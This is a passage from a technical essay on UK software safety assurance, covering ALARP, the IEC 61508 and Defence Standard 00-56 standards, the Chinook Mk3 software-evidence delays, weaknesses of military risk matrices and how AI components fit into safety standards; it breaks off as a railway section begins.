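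The defence works against a demand for proof, but it is a weaker answer to the ALARP question, because a developer who cannot demonstrate a lower failure rate may still be able to achieve one, or to add a simple backup. Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, replied with a different argument, that the initial failure rate matters little in the long term if something else in the system prevents disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers usually fix a fault once they find it. This argument suits a large fleet that reports its failures, but the operator of a single vessel with a demand every five years would learn very little.

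The strongest argument for the benchmark is that it makes the duty enforceable. An inspector can't observe a failure probability of 1 in 200, but can check whether the company analysed the hazards, tested the valve every three months, kept its documents up to date and had someone sufficiently independent assess the result. The draft third edition adds binding requirements on how independent these checks must be. Companies also know in advance what HSE will expect, which they would not if every case began with experts disputing an unmeasurable number.

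This argument holds even if the techniques do not deliver the failure rates attached to them. Many of the problems that prompted the 1987 guidance were poor workmanship and record-keeping, which process checks can catch. The argument gives an inspector good reason to question non-compliance and to treat compliance as good evidence of care, but it does not show that a compliant system is ALARP. The company still has to consider whether a further measure is worth its cost.

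### Attackers and "reasonably foreseeable" hazards

An ALARP duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, and IEC 61508 uses the same phrase. Ladkin describes what happened when engineers tried to extend it to deliberate attacks. The standard's first edition required engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means unintended use arising from common human behaviour. Finding a flaw in a digital controller can take skilled people months or years, so it hardly counts as common behaviour.

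The 2010 edition added "malevolent or unauthorised action" to the list. Ladkin asks whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged industrial centrifuges, in 2009. Many would say no, but many would say yes once it had happened. Even then, a small company with a few centrifuges might think itself of no interest to the government agencies commonly blamed for Stuxnet. Whether an attack is reasonably foreseeable can therefore depend on what attackers know and whom they want to harm, even when the plant is identical.

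Attacks also undermine the failure probability behind an integrity level. The urn picture of software failure assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker looks for an input that causes failure and supplies it deliberately, perhaps when the vessel most needs its trip. A failure probability of 1 in 200 for demands that arise by chance does not limit how often an attack will succeed.

Under the 2010 text, if an attack was reasonably foreseeable, engineers "should" analyse the threat, and if they found threats they "should" analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements. IEC standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for obligations. Ladkin points out that the text never explicitly obliged anyone to remove or reduce the threat. He proposed making these steps obligatory and requiring the finished system to meet the resulting security requirements. A rival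 proposal would have removed security from hazard analysis. A small group of specialists, including Ladkin, discussed the two proposals. When the duty of care came up, the chair said that "we are not concerned with the law here".

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards for detailed security requirements, though it calls protective measures "essential" where an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable security risk. A company that relies on IEC 61508 alone would therefore only partly address a hazard that the law may well expect it to control.

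### AI techniques and the third edition

The techniques in IEC 61508 assume that people write a specification and then write code to meet it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, notes that developers build AI algorithms using very different methods from those conventional safety standards recommend. Developers therefore cannot show compliance with conventional good practice in the usual way and need alternative safety arguments. The IET found no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. It advises a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

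The draft third edition sorts software into three "technology classes" to deal with AI. Part 1, the general part, applies as it stands to class I software, but applies to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope gives no corresponding way to apply it to class III software, although integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

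The groundwork for this is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It describes risk factors and available methods for three uses of AI:

- inside a safety function, such as a trip that has learned to recognise a dangerous reaction;
- in control of equipment that a conventional safety function protects;
- as a tool for designing safety functions.

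TS 22440 is meant to turn this description into requirements. According to BSI's notice of the project, the existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt.

An AI controller guarded by a conventional trip fits the older method best, because engineers can still assign the trip a level and build it in the ordinary way. But the AI affects how often the trip has to act. If a learned controller let the pressure run too high once a year instead of once every five years, the trip on the example vessel would be allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the strictest figure in the SIL 2 band. The company would need to know how often its controller made such mistakes, and that rate might change with each retraining.

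These documents were still unfinished in 2026. IEC registered the final draft of the third edition's software part in June, and IEC's listing for Part 1 (2026) gives 13 November as the close of voting. The comment period on the committee draft of TS 22440's third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April, according to ISO/IEC. Until the committees finish the TS 22440 series, on which Class II software depends, a British company that puts a learned model in a safety function has to make its safety argument from first principles, with IEC 61508 as a guide to the parts of the system that people still specify and code.

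## Defence Standard 00-56 and the Chinook Mk3 helicopters

A chemical company can base much of its ALARP case on recognised good practice such as IEC 61508, but the armed forces have less good practice to rely on. The Ministry of Defence's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2007), a procedure for its project teams, warned that good practice was unlikely to cover every risk of most military systems, especially the risks that arise from what a system does. The teams had to weigh costs against benefits themselves, and they needed evidence from contractors to do this for equipment the contractors had designed.

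Defence Standard 00-56 sets out the safety work and evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence requires from contractors. It applies through the contract, so its effect depends largely on what the contract asks for. In 2001 Boeing delivered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters that met their contract. The ministry kept them out of service for most of a decade because it could not show that their software was safe.

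### From prescribed methods to safety arguments

In the 1990s the ministry used 00-56 alongside a separate software standard, 00-55. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, contrasts the ministry's earlier, prescriptive standards with Issue 4 of 00-56, which states what a contractor must achieve but not how. The ministry made this change in two steps, in 2004 and 2007. Each version of the standard is based on a different assumption about software.

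| Version | What the contractor provides | What this assumes about software |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s, 00-56 with 00-55 | Work done by prescribed methods | Software built by the right methods is safe enough |
| 2004 and 2007 | A safety argument with evidence, in proportion to the risk | Assessors can judge whether the evidence supports the argument |
| Issue 8, 2023 | A safety argument, with qualitative estimates where numbers are impracticable | Contractor and ministry can settle on sound judgements without a failure rate to check them against |

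*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) cites a 2001 assessment by John McDermid, a safety specialist at the University of York. He found no evidence that the processes prescribed for higher integrity levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

Habli and colleagues, also at York, trace the difficulty to two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes chance, or "aleatoric" uncertainty, in how often the software will fail in use. A rigorous process reduces ignorance, or "epistemic" uncertainty, by giving people better grounds for trusting the test results and proofs. A developer who offers a good process as evidence of a required failure rate therefore still needs to argue that the confidence gained is enough for that rate.

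They illustrate such an argument with a long-range air-to-air missile, whose software must not launch it too early. The target failure rate is 2 in 100 million. The designers use two different interlock components, so each can be less reliable than the target, provided the two are diverse enough. This design choice directly affects the failure rate. The argument then turns to tests and a mathematical analysis of each component's states, which increase confidence in the component but don't make it fail less often. Evidence about process comes last, to show that the test results deserve trust, such as whether the testers were independent of the designers and whether each test traces back to a safety requirement.

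Issue 4 still said that contractors should define quantitative integrity requirements for complex electronics, as Habli and colleagues note. But Habli and colleagues also say that statistical testing before release can only demonstrate failure rates down to roughly one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. A contractor with a stricter target therefore had to persuade the ministry by other means that the software met it.

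### How much confidence is enough

Issue 4 required an argument "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system" but gave little guidance on how to judge one. The ministry paid a York team to write a Standard of Best Practice (the "SoBP" in the paper's title), and the team completed the first version in August 2009.

Under this guidance, a software safety argument has to establish four things:

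- The software's safety requirements are complete and accurate.
- The software satisfies them.
- Each requirement can be traced up to a hazard and down to the code.
- The software and the process behind it are good enough for the evidence to be trusted, with no basic errors such as division by zero.

The team uses "assurance" for justified confidence that a claim is true, and "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that weakens this confidence. Nobody can know everything relevant to a program's safety, so some deficits always remain. For each deficit, assessors consider how much the whole argument depends on the affected claim and how much the missing information would add to confidence in it. For example, a claim about the component that votes between channels needs more support than a claim about a component with less responsibility for reducing risk.

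The guidance then sorts deficits into regions modelled on those of ALARP. An intolerable deficit cannot be justified, however much it would cost to close. A broadly acceptable one needs no further work. Developers may leave a deficit between these two regions only if the cost of closing it would be disproportionate to its impact. Menon and colleagues call the result "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". Their wording requires disproportion but omits the word "gross", so it may be more lenient than the legal test for risk.

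Extra evidence makes finished software safer only if it changes what engineers do, so its value depends on the chance that it will. Suppose reviewers see a 1 in 10 chance that some display software contains a fault that would cause one crash, killing ten people, during the fleet's life. If the fault exists, analysing the source code would have a 50% chance of finding it, and the engineers would then correct it. At £2m for each death prevented, the analysis has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.5 × £20m, or £1m. If the chance of a fault were 1 in 100, the expected value would be £100,000. The York team accepts that such a calculation is possible in theory, but expects a qualitative discussion to be more useful in many cases.

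A qualitative discussion can go wrong when both sides want the project to succeed. Habli and colleagues concede that assessing assurance is always subjective, and think what matters is that the argument's writer and reader can agree that it is sufficient. But the two can agree and both be wrong. As a partial remedy, the guidance requires evidence of a search for "counter-evidence", meaning facts that could refute the argument.

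When developers cannot justify a deficit, the project enters a "containment" phase. Managers can add assurance work, repeat earlier work, or reduce the risk elsewhere in the system. If none of these is enough, they stop and consider changing the circumstances in which the software is used. Menon and colleagues say the Chinook Mk3 project suffered from a lack of such guidance, with difficulties over both its engine control software and its cockpit displays.

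### Lost capability as a cost

Issue 4 also changed the cost side of the ALARP comparison to include "the loss of defence capability as well as financial or other resource costs". Under the ministry's 2007 procedure, project teams were to count delay and reduced capability when they weighed a safety measure.

In an invented example, a modification costs £1m and would cut the chance of a fatal crash in a small helicopter fleet by 1 in 2,000 a year for 20 years. With ten people aboard and each life valued at £2m, the benefit is £200,000. The modification costs five times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the ministry must fit it. But the work would ground the fleet for three months. If the ministry values those three months at more than £1m, the total cost exceeds ten times the benefit and the ministry may refuse.

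An airline's loss from grounding aircraft appears in its accounts, but three months' use of military helicopters has no market price. The outcome therefore depends on a value that the ministry chooses, and the ministry also wants to keep the helicopters flying.

A better argument for counting capability is that losing it can lead to deaths. If the troops had to travel by road for those three months, they might face an extra 1 in 50 chance of an ambush that killed ten of them. The expected loss would be 0.2 lives, while the modification would save 0.1 over 20 years, so the ministry should wait for a quieter period before grounding the fleet. But here the ministry does not need to treat capability as a cost at all, because it can count the deaths on the road as a risk, and others can challenge the estimate. Capability is hardest to handle when no one has said what losing it would lead to.

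Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, a project could not claim that a risk was ALARP merely because the original budget left no room for further improvement. A risk in the unacceptable region remained unacceptable even if it was ALARP, unless there were exceptional reasons for the activity. Teams could also set stricter limits for the public than for trained personnel.

The current definition of ALARP, in Issue 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), no longer mentions capability and uses the same terms as civilian law. Capability still affects decisions under the standard. Issue 8 states that "operational necessity" can lead the ministry to decline a safety change, and that an update may have to wait if it would take equipment out of operational use. In those cases the ministry looks for other ways to control the risk.

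### The Chinook Mk3

In 1995 the ministry ordered 14 Chinook Mk2a helicopters. Six flew satisfactorily from the start. Boeing modified the other eight for the special forces to a new standard, the Mk3, which included larger fuel tanks. The price was £259m.

The eight helicopters arrived in December 2001. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* describes how the ministry spent the following years trying to make them available for operations. Boeing had met the terms of the contract, but the ministry lacked enough evidence that the avionics software met British defence standards, because the contract had not required anyone to analyse the software against them.

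The analysts would have needed the source code. *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, says an "ill defined" contract prevented easy access to the code, which it calls key to certifying the aircraft as airworthy. Army Technology, a trade publication, reported that officials ordered the helicopters without asking for the code, and that Boeing then refused to provide it, citing intellectual property.

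Without the code, nobody could do the kind of static analysis that Nuclear Electric used at Sizewell B. The good record of the six Mk2a aircraft was weak evidence because they did not have the Mk3's modifications. Flight testing could have supported only a modest claim. The ministry therefore could not tell whether the software was dangerous, and it had no sound basis for placing the risk in the tolerable region or the unacceptable one.

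It responded with strict flying limits. According to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004), crews could fly the Mk3 only in clear weather and above 500 feet. These limits make sense as a safeguard, since a pilot who can see the ground from a safe height depends less on cockpit displays, but they made the helicopters of little use to special forces.

The ministry first tried to bring the aircraft up to the standard it wanted through a project called "Fix to Field", which progressed very slowly. In 2007 it switched to a "reversion" project, which would make the helicopters operational sooner but with less capability. The defence minister Baroness Taylor defended the choice as the quickest way to get more Chinooks to Afghanistan (Ministry of Defence, *MoD responds to NAO report on Chinook MK3 helicopters*, 2008). The helicopters joined the RAF about eight years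 after delivery (Shephard Media, *Mk3 Chinook joins the ranks, finally*). The full delay was longer, since Public Finance reported that the National Audit Office had counted even entry into service by 2007 as nine years late.

Estimates of the cost vary. In 2004 the National Audit Office expected the ministry to need another £127m, for a total of £386m. By June 2008 Edward Leigh, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, put the total at more than £422m and "probably substantially more" (Public Finance, *Chinook procurement slammed*, 2008). The Independent reported almost £500m that month. Shephard Media gives an extra cost of only £112m, which probably leaves out some of the spending in the other totals. At £422m, each helicopter cost about £53m, compared with £32m at the original price.

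Keeping the Mk3s in hangars removed the risk from their software, but it also moved some of the risk to other aircraft and to soldiers who went without helicopters. In 2002 the ministry fitted some of its Mk2a helicopters with navigation units, thermal imagers, moving maps and night-vision goggles so that they could fly in low light, which the National Audit Office describes as a short-term measure. The Independent reported that the auditors considered the arrangement "sub-optimal" and that it had raised safety concerns among pilots.

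The ministry's own procedure suggests that it could not have flown the Mk3s earlier just by counting lost capability as a cost, as Issue 4 allowed from 2007. Lost capability could justify not reducing a tolerable risk further, but the ministry first had to show that the risk was tolerable, and for that it needed the missing evidence.

### Paying for evidence before it is needed

In 1995 the ministry could have made access to the source code a condition of the order. Boeing might have charged more or refused, but the ministry would have known that before committing £259m. After delivery, only Boeing could supply the evidence, and it had already fulfilled its contract.

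The timing also affects the ALARP comparison, because evidence that would have been cheap to obtain at the design stage can later become so expensive that its cost looks grossly disproportionate. If a buyer could count the full later cost, failing to ask for evidence early would make its safety duty easier to meet. A fairer comparison would use what the evidence would have cost when the buyer should have asked for it. The ministry did not try to benefit from its omission in this way, since it kept the helicopters out of service.

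Issue 8 addresses several of the problems that the Mk3 exposed. Its requirements apply equally to new designs, existing products and purchases through foreign governments. A contractor who has used other standards must supply equivalent evidence. If a restriction such as a foreign export control would prevent an independent safety auditor from seeing evidence, the contractor must inform the ministry at the earliest opportunity. The ministry also replaced "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements to avoid commercial ambiguity. Similar ambiguity weakened the security steps in IEC 61508.

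The ministry can still forget to ask for what it needs. Issue 8 warns that the contractor might not have to deliver the safety case. If the ministry wants another company to take over support, the contract must provide for handing the safety case over. The ministry can also tailor the requirements to each contract, and its guidance on the standard describes tailoring as particularly effective for urgent operational needs. But when a purchase is urgent, a project team is also most likely to leave out evidence that it will need later.

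### What Issue 8 accepts in place of a number

Only an accountable person in the ministry can judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable, so the contractor must supply the information that person needs. The contractor must estimate the likelihood of each failure that could contribute to a hazard. Clause 9.7.13 requires qualitative estimates where it is "not practicable to quantify likelihood". Clause 9.8.2 does the same for the likelihood and severity of accidents, but the contractor must also justify these estimates, base them on a reasonable worst case and get the ministry's agreement. The contractor must also record the assumptions, data and judgements behind the estimates so that someone else can reconstruct them.

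Allowing a judgement in words, as these clauses do, is more honest than requiring a figure nobody can support. Ashmore's example of a tiny invented probability shows how such a figure can send money to the wrong part of a system. But Issue 8 gives no criteria for when quantifying is impracticable, and clause 9.7.13, unlike 9.8.2, does not require the ministry's agreement. A contractor could call a failure "remote" to avoid feasible tests, such as the fast automated runs Ashmore's team used. A careful buyer would therefore settle in the contract which functions the contractor must test statistically and which it may judge in words.

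Issue 8 handles safety functions, such as a trip or an interlock, in a similar way. The contractor must set either a probability of failure or a minimum level of "design integrity". According to a note, design integrity covers the rigour of the development process "in place of an absolute probability of failure". The glossary, however, defines it as the extent to which a design is free from flaws that could contribute to a hazard. Treating a rigorous process as equivalent to a product free from such flaws brings back the assumption behind the prescriptive standards that Habli and colleagues criticised.

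Other parts of Issue 8 make up for some of this. The safety case must draw on diverse evidence, so that one error does not undermine the whole argument, and the contractor's engineering must be able to find counter-evidence. Issue 8 imposes no integrity scheme of its own. It leaves contractors to use civil standards such as DO-178 for aircraft, and refers them to a current version of 00-55 for software and other programmable parts.

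### Learned components and the directive on AI

An assessor can trace a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 200 feet" to particular lines of conventional code, but a machine-learning component has no corresponding lines. Under Issue 8, contractors who cannot trace a requirement into a learned component must preserve the requirement's intent, record their approach in the safety management plan, and provide "alternative arguments" that the component meets it.

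Issue 8 does not say what would make an alternative argument adequate, and it puts these points in notes that support the binding clauses. The York team's method offers a way to judge adequacy. It treats the missing trace as an assurance deficit, and assessors can ask how much the safety argument depends on it. The deficit might be acceptable in a learned component that sorts maintenance photographs for a human inspector. If the component decides when a missile may launch, no amount of testing might be enough to justify the deficit.

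Learned and autonomous systems can also surprise their designers in service. Under Issue 8, the contractor should analyse unexpected behaviour to find out whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence to the safety case. Some systems operate so remotely that nobody may notice an incident, so Issue 8 calls automated logging "a vital tool". It also advises contractors and the ministry to plan early for access to the large, fast-changing data behind a learned component.

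The ministry now also has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) set policy within defence, and Issue 8 of the standard states that contractors are unlikely to be able to apply them directly. Instead, the contractor works with the ministry to identify the relevant policies and turn them into specific safety requirements for the product. A general aim such as dependability has to become something an assessor can check, for example a maximum rate of missed obstacles on an agreed set of test images. If the contract does not include the requirement or the means of checking it, the directive gives the ministry little power over the supplier.

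For a learned component, the ministry would need to contract for more than source code, because the code that runs a model is a poor guide to how the model will behave. Useful contract terms would cover the training and test data, a record of each retraining, service logs, and the right to run new tests on the version in use. A supplier may guard its training data as closely as Boeing guarded its code. The ministry would also need to negotiate the same terms for every retrained version.

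## Military risk matrices when probabilities are unknown

When a contractor calls a software failure "remote" because nobody can measure its rate, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) still has to decide how serious the risk is and who may accept it. Its staff usually start with a risk matrix, which classes the risk by the likelihood and severity bands they choose.

### The matrix for military flying

MOD's *RA 1210* sets the rules for managing risks to life in military aviation. Issue 9, from September 2025, contains this matrix:

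| Likelihood | Minor: reportable injuries | Major: specified injuries | Critical: one or two deaths among personnel involved | Catastrophic: three or more such deaths, or one member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times a year | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Occasional: at least once a year | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Remote: at least once in 10 years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
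| Improbable: unlikely in 10 years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Issue 10 replaced this version on 4 June 2026, according to the update history of MOD's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2026).

A reportable injury keeps someone off normal work for more than seven days, and specified injuries are more serious ones listed in health and safety regulations. Assessors base severity on the worst credible outcome, so a fault that usually causes only a fright counts as catastrophic if it could plausibly cause a crash with three deaths.

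The class determines who owns the risk. A Delivery Duty Holder owns low risks, an Operating Duty Holder owns medium and high risks, and a Senior Duty Holder owns very high ones. All three answer personally to the Secretary of State through their chain of command. If an accident could provoke a political reaction, for example because many people would die at once, a Senior Duty Holder should own the risk whatever its class.

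### From a class to an ALARP argument

In military aviation, every risk to life must be ALARP and tolerable, including those in the lowest class. The class affects who must be convinced and how strong the argument must be, because MOD wants duty holders to apply a larger disproportion factor to higher risks. The Operating Duty Holder sets out the argument in an annual safety statement. The risk register must also record the reasons for rejecting any safeguard as grossly disproportionate.

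Equipment projects typically use four classes, A to D. *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), by the ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), connects these to HSE's three regions. In its example, class A is unacceptable, B and C are tolerable, and D is broadly acceptable. A project must therefore show that a class B or C risk is ALARP, while a class A risk normally stops the activity. Classes B and C can differ in who may accept the risk, or in the disproportion factor.

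### Choosing a likelihood band for software

MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page in its safety toolkit, lists three sources for a likelihood estimate: the judgement of experts who know similar systems, historical data, and models such as fault trees, which show how component failures combine. A fault tree still needs a figure for how likely the software is to fail. When assessors don't have one, for example for a flight display that might show a false height, they can use four substitutes, each of which can go wrong.

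- **Expert judgement.** An engineer calls the failure improbable because no cause comes to mind. Psychologists have found that people treat difficulty in imagining a cause as a sign that an event is unlikely.
- **Analogy.** An earlier display flew for ten years without trouble. This says little if the new one runs different code or flies in different conditions.
- **Integrity level.** The developers built the display to a demanding level, so assessors give it the matching failure rate. IEC 61508 allows this by convention, but the aviation standard DO-178C rejects it.
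- **Credit for other barriers.** Assessors expect false readings once a year, but also expect the pilot to miss only 1 in 100 of them. The accident moves from "occasional" to "improbable", entirely because of an assumption about the pilot.

*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Nancy Leveson, 2019) describes the official assessment of a version of the Black Hawk helicopter, which rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessment considered only two safeguards, redundant hardware and rigorous software development, and neither corrects a wrong requirement.

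Leveson's own method, STPA, looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It produced realistic scenarios for all the failures that the assessment had dismissed as improbable. She also describes a naval vessel that went into service on the basis of its official assessment and hit a nuclear submarine within two months, in circumstances that resembled a scenario from the STPA analysis. The method's inventor chose both cases, so they show that matrices can mislead but not how often they do.

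The matrix itself can also bias estimates. MOD warns that experts who know where its boundaries lie may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. Qualitative risk ratings of AI models could be biased in the same way.

A band's definition in words can even conflict with its definition in numbers. MOD's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), which covers munitions, gives example bands in both forms. An "occasional" accident is likely to happen several times in the life of the system, and has a frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, measured per firing for launches. If the army buys 500 missiles and expects three to explode too early, the accident fits the verbal definition of "occasional", but its frequency is 6 in 1,000 firings, which belongs two bands higher, in "frequent".

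The same code calls for worst-case assumptions where information is missing. This is the safest rule for software without data, but applied strictly it would put every hazard from that software in the top likelihood band, giving projects a strong incentive to find some basis for a lower one.

### Splitting one hazard into many

Suppose the boundary between two likelihood bands is 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that false height readings will kill a crew member at a rate of 5 in 10,000 a year, which is above the boundary. Another team lists ten causes, such as a faulty sensor, an out-of-date reading and a mistake in converting units, and gives each a rate of 5 in 100,000 a year. Every entry is now below the boundary, although the aircraft is just as dangerous.

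The table uses the munitions code's example bands and the class table from Issue 2 of Defence Standard 00-56, and treats one death as "critical".

| Entries in the register | Rate for each entry | Likelihood band | Class of each entry | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 10,000 | Probable | A | 5 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 in 100,000 | Occasional | B | 5 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 in 1,000,000 | Remote | C | 5 in 10,000 |

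Splitting can also distort the ALARP comparison. Suppose an independent height warning costs £100,000 and would prevent the accident whatever the cause. Over 25 years, at £2m for each death prevented, its benefit would be £25,000. The cost is four times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the project must fit the warning. If the team considers each of the ten causes separately, the benefit for each is only £2,500. The cost is then 40 times the benefit, so the team would reject the warning for every cause.

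MOD calls this "accident splitting" and accepts that there is no single correct level of detail for the entries. Splitting can be honest, since engineers have to separate causes to fix them. The error is to give each cause its own risk class. Strictly, a matrix applies to accidents, so the team should class the accident once and list its causes underneath.

The ministry requires aviation duty holders to keep an aggregated view of their risks, but entries are hard to add up when they use words instead of numbers. Suppose a register contains ten "improbable" causes of a fatal accident, each with a true rate of once in 20 years. Together they would cause a fatal accident every two years on average. The combined risk is medium and belongs to an Operating Duty Holder, but the register lists ten low risks that belong to someone more junior.

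The real total can be higher still because, as Leveson points out, assessors usually consider failures one at a time. A crew might cope with losing any one of its height reading, its heading or its view of the ground, but crash if it lost all three at once, and no entry in the register would cover that accident.

### What Cox proved

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that some of these problems come from the grid and would remain even if everyone chose the right bands. He defined risk as probability multiplied by impact, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proofs.

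Cox's first complaint was poor resolution, because hazards in the same cell get the same class however much they differ. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Similarly, according to MOD's toolkit, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100 if each likelihood and severity band covers a factor of ten.

Matrices can also rank hazards in the wrong order, particularly when more likely accidents are less severe. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and the probability and impact of every hazard add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 as medium, although its risk (probability times impact) is only 0.065. It rates a hazard with 0.375 for both as low, although its risk is about 0.14. Here every low hazard is riskier than every medium one,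 so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

Cox then showed that a matrix needs at least three colours if every risk in its top class, red, is to exceed every risk in its bottom class, green. The third colour is needed because red and green cells cannot share an edge. Lines of equal risk slope downwards, because a more severe accident carries the same risk only if it is less likely. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, one of these lines would cross it, and some points in the green cell would be riskier than some in the red.

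Cox also required that any line along which probability and impact both rise cross another colour if it passes from green to red, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a four-by-four grid meets all the conditions. In that pattern, the left column and bottom row are green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the rest are yellow.

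Two corners of the military aviation matrix are medium where Cox's pattern would have green. The matrix also has four classes and bands of unequal width, so his pattern doesn't apply directly. It does pass his basic test, because the largest fatal risk in the low class is smaller than the smallest in the very high class. The first is two deaths slightly less than once in ten years, or about 0.2 deaths a year, and the second is one death a year.

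The matrix's middle risk classes are less reliable. Losing a transport aircraft with 100 people aboard once in 20 years would kill five people a year on average, but the matrix classes this risk as medium. It classes an accident that kills one crew member every year as high. The separate rule on political reaction would probably send the transport aircraft risk to a Senior Duty Holder anyway, so it would be owned at the right level, but the matrix would still rank it below the less deadly accident.

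There is little evidence on how consistently people choose the bands. Leveson wrote in 2019 that she knew of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, reliability or predictive power. Experiments that gave several teams the same hazards would show how much a risk's class depends on who assessed it.

### What a matrix is good for

Defenders of matrices claim less for them than Cox's critique assumes. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who accepts that matrices have many limitations, values them for getting results quickly from a workshop and presenting the results clearly. The MOD recommends them as a coarse first sift, followed by closer analysis of whatever looks serious. It considers them useful for comparing issues within one system, but not for measuring absolute risk.

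The aviation matrix is deliberately simple. The Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan, recommended a matrix no larger than four by four. MOD says this encourages intelligent assessment instead of "subjective and prescriptive numerical assessments".

Using the matrix also creates a record that others can question. The ministry requires the entry for each risk to give the current band, the band expected after further safeguards, the existing safeguards, the owner and the date of the next review. Duty holders must review every credible risk to life when they take up the post, and nobody may delete old entries.

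The strongest part of the defence is that the matrix can send a decision to the right person even when the likelihood is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. In the aviation matrix, the Operating Duty Holder owns the risk of a catastrophic accident if its likelihood is improbable or remote, and the Senior Duty Holder owns it if the likelihood is any higher. Assessors therefore need to know only whether the accident would happen at least once a year. Three years of service without one would support a lower rate with 95% confidence, provided nothing important changed. Showing that it happens less than once in ten years would take 30 years.

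This works less well for accidents that kill one or two people, where the boundary between a Delivery Duty Holder and an Operating Duty Holder is one accident in ten years. A new aircraft also has no service record, although experts can more easily judge whether it will crash once a year than whether it will crash once a century.

Comparisons between projects are even weaker, because systems differ in how many people they expose and how often they run. Severity labels also vary. In MOD (2023) guidance on general risk assessments, "critical" is the worst of five severity bands, while in aviation it is the second worst of four.

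### The ministry's ALARP leaflets

DE&S's 2013 leaflet contains little about the weaknesses of matrices. Its most useful safeguard is a requirement to set tolerability criteria for judging the combined risk of a whole system. The duty holder must help set them, so that one project doesn't use up the entire "risk budget" for the people exposed. Judging combined risk addresses splitting, but the leaflet doesn't explain how to combine risks that have no numbers.

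DE&S's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) goes further, stating that a matrix gives only a broad indication and should not normally be the sole assessment of the most significant risks. It says teams should validate and quantify the risks that fall in the upper part of the matrix. DE&S wrote it after a review following a fatal accident found that some project teams were using unsuitable tools and relying too heavily on procedures and protective equipment.

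A software hazard can escape this check if its probability is wrongly rated "improbable", which keeps it out of the upper part. DE&S reduces the problem by advising detailed analysis of any accident with very severe consequences, whatever its estimated probability. It also requires quantitative assessment of complex systems where engineering judgement isn't enough. But software is often the part of a complex system whose risk nobody can quantify, and the leaflet offers no separate method for it.

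DE&S stated in 2019 that a risk's position on the matrix doesn't show whether it is ALARP, because the position reflects the size of the risk and not whether anyone could reasonably reduce it further. Suppose a display fault kills one crew member every 20 years on average, which the aviation matrix classes as low. Over ten more years of service, the expected harm is half a death, valued at £1m. If a £200,000 software change would remove the fault, the risk is not ALARP, and the ministry must pay for the change.

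The MOD's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* procedure, *SMP07* (2007), treats a tolerable risk as unacceptable if nobody has shown it to be ALARP. It also warns project teams against responding to a failed test by changing the tolerability criteria, particularly when they could feasibly reduce the risk.

Both leaflets rank design changes above procedures. The 2019 version uses HSE's order: eliminate the hazard, substitute something safer, add engineering controls, introduce administrative controls, and use protective equipment only when the other measures are not enough. The munitions code adds warning devices, which rank below safety devices and above training.

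This order suits software because engineers can follow it without knowing a failure rate. For the false height reading, they would first ask whether the aircraft needs the function, then whether an independent instrument could catch the error. Next they would consider a cockpit warning, and they would rely on an instruction to pilots last. They would still need some idea of the risk to decide when the cost of a better control is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

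The best control may take years to design, and the 2013 leaflet allows a project to declare a risk ALARP in the meantime if it adopts every practicable interim measure, states why the armed forces need the equipment now, and runs a fully costed programme for the permanent solution. If the programme falls behind its timetable, particularly for lack of money, the risk is no longer ALARP.

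## Railway guidance and the lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

Military projects often lack an accepted standard, so their staff place each hazard in a risk matrix and base their safety argument on its position. Railway companies share a large body of standards, and the law lets them accept the risk from a change by showing that it follows a recognised code or closely resembles a system already in use. Neither argument requires a failure rate. On the Cambrian line in Wales, engineers justified part of a new signalling system by comparing it with one still in development in France. In October 2017 that part failed, and trains ran without their temporary speed restrictions.

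### How railway companies decide

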